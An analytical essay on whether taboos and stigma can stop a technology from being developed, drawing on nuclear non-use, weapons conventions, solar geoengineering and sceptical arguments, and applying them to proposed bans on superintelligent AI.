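# Whether Taboos Can Restrain the Development of a Technology

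## What a taboo is and what it would mean to forbid development

A taboo on a technology is a shared conviction that nobody should do some particular thing with it. The two best-known examples are the taboos on using poison gas and nuclear weapons. Armies used gas heavily in the First World War but mostly kept it off the battlefields of the Second, and no state has used a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945. Both taboos restrain people who already have the weapon. Whether a taboo can also keep people from building something in the first place is less settled. Governments and scientists have faced this question over nuclear tests, biological weapons, blinding lasers, human cloning and gene-edited babies. More recently, campaigners have raised it about frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time) and especially superintelligence (AI that surpasses humans in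 most cognitive tasks).

### Norm, taboo and stigma

A norm is a shared expectation about what members of a group ought to do or not do. People often weigh norms against other considerations and break them when the reason seems good enough. A taboo is a norm so strong that people reject the act without weighing its costs and benefits, as most people do with eating human flesh. Stigma is the loss of standing, partners, money or career that comes from being linked to a condemned activity. It can restrain even people who feel no revulsion. A company director with no moral view of a weapon, for example, may still avoid making it because banks might refuse to lend.

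The political scientist Nina Tannenwald gives the standard account of the nuclear case in *Stigmatizing the Bomb* (2005). She defines the nuclear taboo as a de facto prohibition on the first use of nuclear weapons, and locates it in what people believe about non-use rather than in non-use itself. The distinction matters because eight decades without a nuclear strike don't, on their own, show whether leaders felt horror or only fear. On her account, the prohibition has several marks of a taboo. It concerns a danger, people expect terrible and unpredictable consequences if anyone breaks it, and there is a bright line between using a nuclear weapon and not using one.

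The nuclear taboo did not exist in 1945. About 86 percent of Americans surveyed shortly after the war approved of the bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and in 1956 the chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff still expected the world to accept nuclear use in time. Tannenwald traces how the stigma formed. She argues that a first step in stigmatizing anything is to put it in a category of its own. President Truman did some of this when he gave custody of the bombs to a civilian commission instead of the military. A United Nations commission did more in 1948 when it defined "weapons of mass destruction" to include nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, along with any future weapon of comparable destructive effect. From the 1950s, a worldwide protest movement, the non-nuclear states and (for its own reasons) the Soviet Union promoted the stigma against the wishes of the strongest nuclear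 power, the United States, where the Eisenhower administration was trying to make selective nuclear use respectable.

Other scholars think a taboo is the wrong explanation, or at least an unnecessary one. The simplest alternative is deterrence, the view that states hold back because they fear retaliation. The Strategist's *Hiroshima, Nagasaki and seventy years of nuclear non-use* summarizes the argument of T. V. Paul, who prefers to call non-use a "tradition" that rests on the damage a state would do to its own reputation by breaking it. Tannenwald's main reply to the deterrence view is that the United States also held back against enemies who had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, such as the Vietcong. This answers simple deterrence well but Paul less well, because a government can worry about its reputation, or about the precedent it would set, when facing any enemy.

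### The survey evidence

If a taboo means that people reject an act without weighing its harms and benefits, then raising the benefits should not change their answer. Press, Sagan and Valentino (2013) tested roughly this on the American public in *Atomic Aversion*. They asked respondents about a hypothetical strike on al-Qaeda and varied how much more effective nuclear weapons would be than conventional ones at destroying the target. Willingness to use nuclear weapons rose dramatically with the military advantage. Most of those who still objected seemed to fear a precedent that could lead other states to use nuclear weapons against the United States or its allies, which is itself a calculation about consequences. They concluded that the public has only a weak aversion to nuclear use, with few of the features of a taboo.

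Later experiments mostly had similar results. Sagan and Valentino (2017), in *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran*, described a hypothetical war with Iran and found that a majority of Americans prioritized protecting US troops and achieving the war's aims, even if that meant killing millions of foreign civilians. Schwartz (2024) ran three experiments in the United States and one in India, varying which country carried out a nuclear strike. Respondents approved of a strike by an ally about as readily as one by their own government, and approval was high whichever country launched it.

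There is evidence on the other side. Charli Carpenter and Alexander Montgomery reran the Iran experiment with reminders of the ethical and legal rules against targeting civilians, and support fell. Lisa Koch and Matthew Wells got a similar drop by vividly describing the aftermath of a nuclear blast. According to the Arms Control Association's *What the Russian Public Thinks About the Use of Nuclear Weapons*, 71 percent of Russians would oppose a nuclear strike on a military target in Ukraine, and 64 percent disagreed even with a demonstration explosion. But some of the more reassuring surveys concern enemies who have nuclear weapons, and Schwartz points out that this makes them an easy test, because fear of retaliation could produce the same answers.

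A more basic objection is that the public does not decide whether to use nuclear weapons. *Atomic responsiveness* (Smetana, Sukin and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier findings that officials and politicians are strongly averse to nuclear use even when it would bring a major military advantage. In its own experiment, British members of parliament, and British and American government employees, played a national security adviser after an Iranian nerve-gas attack on their country's bases. Participants who read that the public strongly favored a nuclear response were significantly more willing to support one. Officials and politicians may therefore hold something closer to a taboo than the public does, but political pressure can weaken it, which should not happen to a taboo in the strict sense. Nuclear non-use is most safely described as a strong norm that some leaders treat as a taboo. It is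 also the most successful case known, which is a reason to be cautious about expecting a taboo to achieve something harder.

### The nuclear taboo stops at use

The nuclear taboo has never covered making the weapons. Tannenwald writes that it does not entirely prohibit acquiring them or openly preparing to use them, and she contrasts it in this respect with the Hindu taboo on eating beef. While the inhibition on use was taking hold, the United States and the Soviet Union built tens of thousands of warheads, and *What Is the Nuclear Taboo and Is Putin About to Break It?* (MacDonald, 2022) recounts that seven more states developed their own weapons in that time. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 forbids most countries to acquire nuclear weapons, but it lets five states keep theirs pending disarmament. The newer Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons outlaws them for every state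 that joins, but no nuclear-armed state has joined.

Goddard and Larkin (2025), in *Nuclear Shibboleths*, report that practically all the nuclear states are still modernizing their arsenals. They give particular attention to low-yield warheads with precise guidance. Part of the moral case against nuclear weapons is that they kill civilians indiscriminately, so a warhead that supposedly spares civilians could make nuclear use easier to justify. Engineers who design such warheads may be weakening one basis of the taboo without breaking it. Gibbons and Lieber (2018), in *How durable is the nuclear weapons taboo?*, compared the norm of nuclear non-use with the twentieth-century norm against strategic bombing and judged the nuclear norm much more fragile than most analysts think.

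According to the deterrence view, fear of retaliation prevents nuclear use, so somebody has to hold weapons that can retaliate. Some strategists conclude that states must keep improving those weapons for the threat to stay credible. For them, building the weapons and not using them are parts of the same policy. A prohibition on development is therefore more than a stricter version of a prohibition on use. A person can sincerely support a prohibition on use while opposing one on development.

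### Where existing prohibitions apply

A prohibition can apply to any stage of a technology. Research shows that the technology is possible and gives some idea of how to make it. Testing shows whether a design works. Production means making copies, and possession means keeping them. Transfer means giving them, or the means of making them, to someone else, and use means employing the technology for its purpose. From here on, "development" means the research, building and testing that come before production and use.

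| Prohibition | Stage at which it applies | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear non-use taboo | First use | Everything before use |
| Nuclear test bans (1963 and 1996, the second not in force) | Testing by nuclear explosion; the 1963 treaty exempts underground tests | Design, simulation, production, possession |
| Biological Weapons Convention (1972) | Development, production, possession, transfer | Research as such, and work for protective or peaceful purposes |
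| Chemical Weapons Convention (1993) | Development through use | Peaceful chemistry and protective work |
| Blinding laser protocol (1995) | Use and transfer | Research, testing, production, possession |
| National cloning laws | Usually the attempt to create a cloned child; in some countries also the making of cloned embryos | In many countries, laboratory research |
| National germline laws | Usually the start of a pregnancy with an edited embryo | In many countries, editing embryos in the laboratory |

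Only the biological and chemical conventions explicitly forbid development. The cloning and germline laws come close, because in reproductive medicine the first full test of a technique produces a child, so a law against use also blocks the last step of development. A ban on using a weapon does not have this effect, since an army can test the weapon on an empty range.

People who want a ban on building AI systems have run into this gap. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with commentary, would commit its parties not to "develop, deploy, or seek to develop or deploy" superintelligence by any means. The commentary cites the blinding laser protocol as a precedent and quotes its clause on transfer, but acknowledges that this language does not try to stop anyone from testing such a weapon or making one by accident.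 The biological convention would have been a closer match in wording, though its compliance record makes it a less comfortable precedent. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) counts the chemical and biological prohibitions among the most successful in arms control, but adds that even they failed to rein in rogue regimes and terrorists.

### Why development is harder to forbid

Using a weapon is usually a single act on a particular day. If a nuclear weapon went off over a city, the world would know within hours, and would probably soon know whose it was. Very few people can order a nuclear strike; in the United States, Truman reserved that authority for the president. So the taboo only has to restrain a few people, and each of them knows exactly what act is forbidden.

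Development has no such moment. It runs over years, from experiments that nobody would think to forbid to a device that many would, and any line between them is somewhat arbitrary. People can argue in good faith about whether they have crossed it. The work also passes through many hands. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, employed more than 100,000 people, most of whom did not know what they were making. A worker who knows only one valve has nothing to refuse. It is telling that when a group of the project's own scientists objected in the Franck report of June 1945, with the bomb nearly finished, they advocated alternatives to dropping it on Japan. (Large numbers do cut both ways. A project that needs thousands of skilled people gives thousands of them a chance to quit or talk, provided they know what the project is for.)

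Campaigners against an unfinished technology also have no victims to point to. Tannenwald puts the wrongness of killing innocent people at the core of the nuclear taboo, and the survey experiments support her view at least to the extent that vivid descriptions of what a blast does to people make them less willing to approve a strike. These campaigners can offer only forecasts of harm, which their opponents can dispute more easily than a photograph of Hiroshima.

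The same work may also serve good ends. The physics behind the bomb also led to nuclear power and medical isotopes, and the United Nations commission of 1946 was meant to keep atomic energy for peaceful purposes, so it could hardly condemn the whole field. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* similarly argues that broad bans on AI are unlikely to succeed because it is a general-purpose technology with many applications. A taboo requires people to reject an act without weighing its benefits against its harms, and many people will weigh them if the act might also cure a disease.

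A ban on development is also harder to restore once someone breaks it. A prohibition on use can take hold even after armies have broken every earlier restraint, as happened with poison gas, because they can still refrain in each later war. Tannenwald counts such repetition as one of the ways a taboo forms, since non-use becomes a habit and the habit comes to feel like an obligation. A development ban gets little of this reinforcement because nobody notices a year in which the technology wasn't built. Once somebody does build it, others learn that it works.

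Forbidding development may be easier in one respect, because nobody yet depends on the technology. When the nuclear taboo was new, the United States fought it because its defense plans relied on nuclear weapons. A technology that does not exist has no customers and no place in any war plan, so a pre-emptive ban (one that comes before anyone has built or used the technology) requires people to give up only a prospect. The nuclear treaties fit this pattern. Most states without the bomb promised not to acquire it, while the states that had it have declined every treaty that would oblige them to disarm by a fixed date. This evidence is weak, since many of the states that promised gave up little, either because they could not have built a bomb soon or because an ally's arsenal protected them. The advantage also shrinks as development proceeds. Laboratories hire staff and investors put in money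 well before there is a finished product, and by then many people depend on the technology, or at least on the attempt to build it.

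## The view that a technology can be stigmatized before it is built

Some writers believe that people can condemn a technology early and widely enough that nobody finishes it. They dispute the common assumption that somebody will eventually build anything powerful or profitable, though they mostly don't claim that preventing a technology this way is easy, or even likely in a given case.

In his essay "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us", the computer scientist Bill Joy (2000) made an early case for what he called relinquishment, which means limiting the development of the most dangerous technologies by limiting the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge. He worried about genetic engineering, nanotechnology (building things at the scale of molecules) and robotics, above all because their products might copy themselves, so that a single laboratory accident could keep spreading. He settled on relinquishment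 after rejecting two alternatives. He argued that escaping into space would leave most people behind, and that defensive shields would come too late and might be as dangerous as the threat.

Joy's model was the United States' decision to give up biological weapons unilaterally and without conditions. As he tells it, these weapons took enormous effort to create, but rogue states and terrorists could then copy them easily, so the country was safer without them. This argument rests on self-interest and needs no stigma, which enters his plan at enforcement. Inspectors struggle to tell forbidden work from legitimate work when companies use the same methods to make ordinary products, so Joy wanted scientists and engineers to adopt something like the Hippocratic oath and to report violations, even if they would suffer greatly for it. He also thought people had to object early. The Manhattan Project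 continued after Germany's defeat had removed its original purpose, and Joy attributed this mostly to momentum, since the first test was close.

### Restraint as an ordinary event

Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts (a group that studies the future of AI), thinks restraint is much more ordinary than "relinquishment" suggests. *Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022) answers people who fear AI but dismiss any attempt to slow it as hopeless or extreme. Grace lists valuable technologies that, by her guess, ethical or safety worries have slowed drastically. US regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the disease kills about 500,000 people a year. Early genetic engineers paused some of their own experiments and then wrote rules for the rest. Hardly any country pursues human cloning or the genetic modification of people, although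 there is no explicit agreement against them. The physicist Max Tegmark, who heads the Future of Life Institute (a group that campaigns for limits on AI), also cites human cloning as a precedent for turning away from a technology before it exists. Grace's list is quick and mixed, and many of its entries are technologies that people slowed down but eventually used. It does show that expected profit often fails to overcome fairly modest obstacles. For example, Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mold killed bacteria, but nobody seriously tried to turn it into a drug until 1939, although nobody opposed the work.

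Grace also replies to the objection that a rival will build the technology anyway. In her simplest model, two players each hold ten units of value and choose whether to build. Building costs one unit, and a player who builds alone takes everything the other has. A rational player in this game always builds. She then adds a 50 percent chance that if anyone builds, both players lose everything. The expected result for each player becomes:

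| | The other player builds | The other player holds back |
|---|---|---|
| You build | −6 | −1 |
| You hold back | −10 | 0 |

The best choice is now to do whatever the other player does. With the other numbers unchanged, this holds for any chance of destruction between 45 and 90 percent. In that range a norm doesn't have to override anyone's interests, because a player who expects the other to hold back already prefers to do the same. Below 45 percent, building is always the better choice, so stigma has to outweigh the gain. In the original game without any danger, stigma would have to take away more than nine of the ten units, through lost standing, money and partners, to restrain a player who expected the other to build. Grace says she made the numbers up, and they aren't evidence about real probabilities. But the model shows how much her argument depends on builders themselves believing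 that the danger is severe.

### How stigma reaches the people who build

Grace expects broad condemnation to work without a central plan. If enough people think AI progress is bad, she writes, this will "trickle into myriad decisions: job choices, lab policies, national laws". AI Impacts has studied such decisions in a project on what it calls resisted technological temptations, meaning cases where someone could have expected to gain a lot from a technology but gave it up over harms that would mostly fall on others. Jeffrey Heninger wrote the case studies, which cover solar geoengineering, nuclear power and medical trials that deliberately infect volunteers. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* summarizes the lessons and warns that some are speculative.

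A scientist with a disreputable idea first runs into trouble at the journals. Scientists build careers on publications, so when editors won't print work on a subject, anyone who needs a job has a reason to avoid it. Journals can be very effective at holding work back. Around 1940, the physicist Leo Szilard and his colleagues kept nuclear research from helping Germany partly by sending papers to journals, to establish who had found what, and asking the editors to delay publication. Their motive was secrecy rather than distaste for the subject, but editors who share a stigma have the same power to withhold work from print.

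If the work involves human subjects, an ethics board must approve it. AI Impacts estimates that infecting volunteers on purpose might have brought covid vaccines forward by more than a month and saved many thousands of lives. Yet the first such covid trial took place only after several vaccines had passed the usual tests. The members of a board or regulatory agency can expect blame if they approve something that goes wrong, and little credit if it goes well. Nobody holds them responsible for the benefits of a trial they refused. They therefore have reason to be cautious. (Researchers did run at least 60 infection trials of various kinds between 1970 and 2018, so this is a strong norm with exceptions.)

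Funders tend to follow what they take to be official scientific opinion, which may differ from what most scientists privately think. Companies risk more than the loss of a grant. AI Impacts guesses that if Pfizer had infected volunteers in defiance of regulators and medical ethics, the firm would have lost its standing among doctors and might not have survived. Investors may stay away for legal reasons. In *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), a survey of abandoned technologies, Matthijs Maas gives the example of mechanized sawmills in England. Inventors and investors avoided them for centuries because they wrongly believed that Parliament had outlawed them. If a mistaken belief about the law was enough to keep investors away from sawmills, a credible threat of a future ban could keep them away from other technologies. Insurers should respond similarly, by charging more for cover or refusing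 it.

Recruits are perhaps the hardest to replace. Grace points out that a stigma can reduce participation even among people who don't believe in it, who may shun a field because their friends would disapprove, or criticize it because they fear criticism for staying silent. Most people can then act on a belief that only a minority sincerely holds. Such a stigma is powerful but can collapse easily, because people who were only going along have no reason to continue once someone respected openly rejects it.

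A technology that nobody deploys also stays expensive. For many products, the cost of a unit falls as makers gain experience, following the power law C = C₁x^(−b), where x is the total number made so far, C₁ is the cost of the first unit and b measures how fast the makers learn. Each doubling of the total cuts the cost by the same fraction. If that fraction is 20 percent, ten doublings bring the cost down to about 11 percent of the original. Opponents who stop the early units therefore also prevent the savings that would have made later ones attractive. AI Impacts thinks this happened to nuclear power from about 1970. Makers who lack experience also can't make the technology reliable, and its high cost and unreliability make it easy to refuse.

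Stigma restrains a technology only where the builder needs the people who refuse to take part. A government can pay for its own laboratory, keep the results secret and ignore the journals, and AI Impacts names Soviet research on biological weapons as the best example. Norms also vary between countries. Scientific communities span many countries, so their disapproval reaches further than a national law, though some governments care about it less than others.

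### Solar geoengineering

The best example of early stigma is solar geoengineering, which means cooling the planet by reflecting some sunlight back into space. In the most discussed method, stratospheric aerosol injection, aircraft would spray reflective particles high in the atmosphere, where volcanic eruptions already have a similar effect. In AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023), Heninger puts the direct cost at $1–10 billion a year and the benefit to the world at $1–10 trillion a year by mid-century. Indirect costs, such as less solar power and perhaps slower crop growth, might add another $100 billion a year or less. Even with the least favorable of these figures, the benefits would be about nine times the costs.

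The gain to any one actor is far smaller. Heninger estimates that a large country would come out ahead by something on the order of $10 billion a year. A coastal city could protect itself with levees for a similar price or less. An oil company might hope to save its market, but the largest ones earn $10–25 billion a year, and Heninger considers the net benefit to them marginal. So large countries have the clearest reason to go ahead, and none has tried. (The estimates also assume that the method would work roughly as its supporters hope, which many climate scientists doubt.)

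Heninger describes opposition at three stages: scientific papers, outdoor experiments and deployment. An obstacle at one stage blocks the stages after it. Opposition to papers gave way in 2006, when Paul Crutzen, who had won a Nobel Prize for his work on the ozone layer, published an essay in the journal *Climatic Change* about putting sulphur into the stratosphere. According to BioEd Online's *Should we flood air with sulphur*, he told a reporter that cutting emissions would be best but looked like "a pious wish", and that the sulphur idea would need 20 years of intensive international research before anyone could use it. The journal ran commentaries by other scientists alongside his essay, which *Geo-engineering in vogue…* (Gavin, 2006) described as unusual. The idea was decades old, and much of the essay's effect came from Crutzen's reputation. According to UC San Diego's *Geoengineering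 Plans Must Account for Ecosystem Impacts*, the climatologist Stephen Schneider remarked that with Crutzen "the messenger was the message".

It is questionable whether Crutzen broke a real taboo. Lawrence and Crutzen use the word in the title of *Was breaking the taboo on research on climate engineering via albedo modification*, and they describe the earlier research as very limited. But for *Mapping the landscape of climate engineering*, Oldham, Szerszynski and colleagues (2014) searched databases of papers and patents up to 2013 and traced the published literature back to 1971. They also found that the journal *Climatic Change* had printed a set of papers in 1996 on whether humanity could or should engineer the climate. A subject that a leading journal covers at such length isn't taboo in the strict sense. "Stigma" is probably the better word, since scientists could publish on the subject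 but few seem to have wanted to.

The growth in research after Crutzen's essay was also smaller than AI Impacts suggests. Heninger gives one or two papers a year before 2006 and over 50 by 2009, and the project's summary, citing Oldham and colleagues, says the number rose more than twentyfold in two years. Oldham and colleagues counted 21 papers on all kinds of climate engineering in 2007 and 72 in 2008. Most of the additional papers were about removing carbon dioxide from the air, a different approach from Crutzen's. On solar methods alone, they found 16 papers from 1990 to 2007, then 15 in 2008 and 49 in 2013. AI Impacts seems to have compared the early figures for solar papers with later totals for the whole field. Solar papers did increase sharply in 2008, to about 17 times the earlier yearly average, but that average was less than one. By 2008, environmental groups and governments had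 also begun paying attention. In May of that year, the members of the UN Convention on Biological Diversity adopted a de facto moratorium on fertilizing the oceans, which they extended to climate engineering in general in 2010. Crutzen very likely helped to make the subject respectable, but he was not alone, and the change was slow. Physics Today's *The urgent need for research governance of solar geoengineering* places solar geoengineering on the fringes of climate research for several years after his essay.

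Opposition to outdoor experiments held up much better. Heninger counts two attempts since 2010 to test stratospheric injection outdoors, and neither had gone ahead by March 2023. The British project SPICE had canceled its balloon launch. Harvard researchers planned a privately funded field trial, which Pierrehumbert (2017) called "reckless". Heninger attributes the failures to two kinds of pressure. Most climate scientists oppose geoengineering, the UN panel that reviews climate science doesn't recommend experiments, and public funders rarely pay for them. Environmental groups also campaign against particular projects, with indigenous groups where they can, and persuade advisory committees or governments to refuse permission. The success of such small groups is surprising, and AI Impacts admits that the reasons for it are still not completely clear.

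Governments are reluctant to deploy a method that nobody has shown to be safe, and opponents of the experiments that could show this cite the same lack of evidence. This is the clearest case of stigma keeping a technology unproven, which makes it easier to reject. Stigma explains the lack of experiments better than the lack of deployment. AI Impacts suggests that governments lose little by waiting to deploy, because spraying would take effect within months or years and the harm from warming is not yet very great.

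*Why do actors oppose the development and use of solar Geoengineering technologies* sorts the objections of governments, campaigners and academics into eight kinds. Most concern consequences, such as physical risks, delay in cutting emissions or the difficulty of governing the technology. Only two, technological hubris and violating the Earth's integrity, look much like the objections behind a taboo, which would stand even if the technology worked perfectly. People who object because of the technology's risks could change their minds if the risks of warming came to look worse.

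Some scientists may now be doing so. Kaufman's *Who's Ready to Think About Blocking Out the Sun?* (2025) reported growing scientific interest as climate forecasts worsened, although more than 40 experts had warned that September that geoengineering was extremely unlikely to work and likely to have dangerous consequences. The Carnegie Endowment's *Geoengineering* (2025) found that people increasingly present geoengineering as an emergency remedy. Respectable institutions have become involved too. Möller and Young's *Why we need to explore conflict and competition around solar geoengineering* acknowledges funding from ARIA, a British government research agency, for work on how to govern the technology, and the American Academy of Arts and Sciences published Poulin's *Solar Radiation Modification (SRM) Primer* (2026). But in mid-2025 researchers were still doing almost all their work in climate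 models, and scientists quoted by CleanTechnica (2026) complained that nobody had rigorously modeled different scenarios or formally compared the results. Their complaint may be too strong, since Oldham and colleagues mention a 2011 proposal for running standard experiments on a range of models.

While scientists were becoming more willing to study solar geoengineering, some American politicians set out to ban it. Legal Planet's *The Politics of Geoengineering Are Getting Stranger* (2025) describes a surge of state bills to prohibit it, and a move by the head of the US Environmental Protection Agency against one tiny start-up that claimed to be doing it. The article attributes this to belief in "chemtrails" (the conspiracy theory that aircraft trails contain secretly sprayed chemicals), confusion with cloud seeding, and a convergence of populists on the right and left. The scientists who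 first made the subject disreputable had quite different reasons. A stigma can evidently spread to people who misunderstand the technology, and it may be no weaker among them. Grace similarly argues that people who want to use regulation to slow a whole field don't need to understand its details.

### Technologies that nobody remembers

One well-studied case can't show how often restraint happens. Maas's essay for Verfassungsblog covers many more, and he argues that even a long list would leave cases out. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all gave up radiological weapons, which would have scattered "death dust". Edward Teller planned a 10-gigaton bomb, some 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, but it was never built. Governments started or considered between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programs and abandoned most of them.

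He argues that such lists are too short, first because everyone remembers a terrible new weapon or a failed treaty, while a canceled project ends up as a footnote if anybody recorded it at all. Even in the recorded cases, when a state turns down a promising technology because of its risks or for moral reasons, later observers tend to assume that the technology never would have worked, and that the state would have raced to build it if it could have. People then take the shortage of known cases as proof that restraint is impossible, and use that belief to explain away the next case they find.

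Maas is probably right about this bias, but it supports the case for restraint in general more than the case for stigma. By his own account, states and companies also dropped technologies because of cost, bureaucratic infighting, political instability or a belief that something else would work instead. He finds genuine concern about risk, treaty commitments, international standing or public pressure in only "a few cases". There is also an opposite bias, because people forget stigmas that fail completely, and nobody knows which group of forgotten cases is larger. In vitro fertilization, for example, met fierce moral condemnation in the 1970s and is now routine, so a historian who looked only for unbuilt technologies would miss it.

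### The same writers on AI

Maas doesn't think his history offers a reliable plan for AI, and regards restraint as a backup strategy. He finds that when a country or company gave up a technology on its own, often any benefit was distant and uncertain with nothing profitable to sell along the way, or a single institution was in control, or the public disliked the idea. He judges these conditions absent or weaker for AI. AI also lacks many of the features that have helped states agree on joint bans of weapons.

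AI Impacts is more hopeful that norms could constrain AI, but sees a problem with the timing. Stigma limited geoengineering by keeping the subject out of a small research community, whereas AI already has a huge literature and many people whose careers depend on it. Rules would also need a boundary that outsiders can see. Neighbors and inspectors soon notice a nuclear power plant under construction, but a data center training an AI system may look just like one updating a search engine.

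Even a strong norm might not stop enough builders. Two nuclear plants produce roughly twice the waste of one, so a country that prevents most of its planned plants prevents most of the waste. But if a single powerful AI system could endanger the whole world, stopping nine builders out of ten might achieve very little.

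## The view that restraint shows a lack of temptation

Sceptics accept that people have left many technologies unbuilt, but they doubt that disapproval was a major reason. In their view, governments and companies give up things that they don't want, can't yet make or can easily replace, and later claim to have acted on principle. Their argument depends on temptation, meaning the net gain, excluding the effects of stigma, that an actor able to build a technology would expect from building it. If temptation was low in every known case of restraint, we can learn little from those cases about a technology that somebody badly wants.

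### The completion conjecture

In *The Future of Humanity* (2009), the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed the boldest version of this view, the technological completion conjecture. In his view, unless scientific and technological work effectively ceases, people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could give them. He argued that funding one line of research instead of another changes which capabilities come first, but the neglected ones still arrive, either by an indirect route or because general progress has made the direct route so easy that a tiny effort is enough.

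Bostrom names two ways the conjecture could be false. A capability might be physically possible but too difficult for people ever to develop. Or people might be able to develop it but never do so, even though science continues. Anyone who hopes to stop a technology permanently through stigma is relying on the second possibility.

The conjecture concerns capabilities, so the absence of a particular machine does not refute it. Sandberg, another Oxford researcher, gives an example in *Differential Technology Development*. Charles Babbage designed a mechanical programmable calculator in the 1820s. Engineers of his day could probably have made it, but nobody built most of it until 1991, long after electronic computers had provided the same capability. The conjecture also has no deadline, so fifty years of restraint can't disprove it, but neither does it give any reason to expect a given technology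 within anyone's lifetime. Bostrom adds that obtaining a capability doesn't mean using it.

Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *The future of AI is already written*, defend a version of this view with more immediate consequences. They wrote it for Mechanize, a company that aims to automate the whole economy and so has a commercial interest in the conclusion. They argue that humanity will develop roughly the same technologies in roughly the same order whatever anyone chooses, and that bans only cause delay. Part of their evidence is that inventors often arrive at the same thing independently. In 1886 an American and a Frenchman who didn't know of each other discovered the same process for smelting aluminum. In 1876 lawyers for two rival inventors of the telephone filed papers with the patent office on the same day.

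This is good evidence that one inventor's refusal rarely matters, because somebody else is usually close to the same invention. It is weaker evidence about norms, because a norm is meant to make all the likely inventors hold back together, and nobody was trying to discourage the telephone.

Their argument about substitutes is better. Countries could restrict nuclear power because coal, gas and hydroelectric dams also produce electricity. For Barnett and colleagues, the real test is a technology that has no substitute, such as nuclear weapons, which many countries built despite international efforts to stop them. Yet most governments that started or considered a nuclear weapons program later abandoned it, which looks like restraint over the technology they chose as the test. A sceptic can answer that some of these governments also had a substitute, since an ally's arsenal protected them. That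 may well be true, but it uses "substitute" broadly, and the sceptic needs to show in each case that the actor regarded the alternative as good enough.

### Which weapons states give up

In *Regulation-Tolerant Weapons, Regulation-Resistant Weapons and the Law of War*, the American law professor Watts (2015) asks why states have readily accepted limits on some weapons, which he calls regulation-tolerant, and refused or ignored limits on others, which he calls regulation-resistant. He examines six traits of weapons and thinks effectiveness may be the most important. States have rarely given up a truly effective weapon for humanitarian reasons. He suspects that the bans on chemical and biological weapons reflect the weapons' limited usefulness as much as the suffering they cause.

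His comparison of gas with incendiary weapons is especially helpful here. Both can reach soldiers in trenches and bunkers, and both cause terrible suffering. But gas is expensive, slow to act and lingers afterwards, and it can blow back onto the army that released it. States eventually banned chemical weapons completely. They restricted incendiaries only where civilians are concentrated, and armies may still lawfully use them against enemy soldiers. If horror alone decided these things, the two should have fared alike. (The comparison isn't perfectly clean, since gas also resembles poison, which most states have long considered dishonorable.)

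Weapons that threaten to upset the existing military order have been harder still to ban. A medieval church council prohibited the crossbow, but soldiers went on using it. Watts explains the ban mainly as an attempt to protect mounted nobles. Several attempts to ban submarines in the twentieth century also failed. In 1899 a peace conference at The Hague agreed to a five-year ban on dropping explosives from balloons. France, Germany, Japan and Russia had all joined that ban but did not ratify its 1907 renewal, and it did nothing significant to limit bombing in later wars.

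Watts finds that states have been somewhat more willing to restrict weapons they haven't yet deployed, which should encourage supporters of pre-emptive bans. But he calls the link tenuous, because states are unlikely to develop or deploy a weapon that obviously breaks the law of war. A sceptic would add that states are also unlikely to deploy a weapon they don't want.

Landmines are a difficult case for this view. They were effective and armies had huge numbers of them, yet campaigners made them so notorious that many states gave them up. The United States, Russia and China, which had invested heavily in mines and so had the most to lose, have been especially resistant to a ban. Watts concedes that politics, culture, history and religion may sometimes matter more than anything about the weapon.

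There is also a tension within Watts's own work. In 2015 he wrote that weapons of minimal or questionable effectiveness are often easy to regulate. In *Autonomous weapons*, Watts (2016) applied the same model to weapons that select and attack targets without human control. He concluded that states were unlikely to accept a specific ban soon, and gave uncertainty about the weapons' effectiveness as a major reason. The two claims are compatible if states are willing to give up a weapon that has disappointed them but not one they haven't properly tried. But a model in which doubtful effectiveness can make regulation either easier or harder doesn't predict much, and the effectiveness of a weapon nobody has built is always uncertain.

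### What would show that stigma did the work

Korzekwa (2023) raises a similar doubt about AI Impacts' own case studies in *What we've learned so far from our technological temptations project*. He puts the value at stake in geoengineering, nuclear power and infection trials at hundreds of billions to trillions of dollars, but society as a whole stood to gain most of it. Earlier covid vaccines would have saved many lives without necessarily earning Pfizer or Moderna any more money, because demand for vaccines was not changing that quickly. Much of the benefit of replacing coal with nuclear power would be better public health, which electricity companies can't charge for. Korzekwa can't tell whether the temptation was closer to $10 billion or $1 trillion, and he calls this the biggest reason to doubt that the cases demonstrate strong resistance to temptation. He also sees some evidence that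 the temptation was strong. Switching from coal to nuclear could save the United States tens of billions of dollars a year in direct costs, and some public agencies exist to pursue benefits that no company can capture.

The sceptics' argument suggests that stigma restrained a technology's development only if someone was able to build the technology, expected to gain from building it, and held back because of the norm. The criterion in AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* is slightly weaker, since it includes cases where an actor *might* have expected to gain.

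Many apparent successes fail this test. A 1977 treaty prohibits the military use of weather modification, but according to Sandberg the technology was limited and unreliable then, and nobody has a militarily useful version today, so states gave up something they could not do reliably. The sceptics' favorite example is human cloning, which they say fails because few people wanted it. Digital audio tape recorders for home use fail because moral disapproval had little part in restricting them. Manufacturers could make them and had customers in mind, but the music industry feared piracy and got them restricted through commercial and legal pressure.

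Outdoor experiments in solar geoengineering are a better test of this view. The British and Harvard teams had workable plans and wanted the results, and opposition seems to have stopped them. But each team stood to gain only data and publications, so this case shows only that stigma can outweigh a small temptation. Deployment does not provide a similar test, because no government has clearly been both ready to deploy the technology and eager for the benefits.

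An inequality makes the test more precise. It is only an illustration, and the numbers in it are invented. Let B be the benefit an actor expects from building, C the cost, S the stigma the actor would suffer if others found out, and q the chance that they do. The actor builds if

B − C − qS > 0.

| Benefit (B) | Cost (C) | Stigma (S) | Chance of exposure (q) | Net result | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
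| 100 | 60 | 50 | 100% | −10 | Stops |
| 100 | 60 | 50 | 20% | +30 | Builds |
| 1,000 | 60 | 50 | 100% | +890 | Builds |

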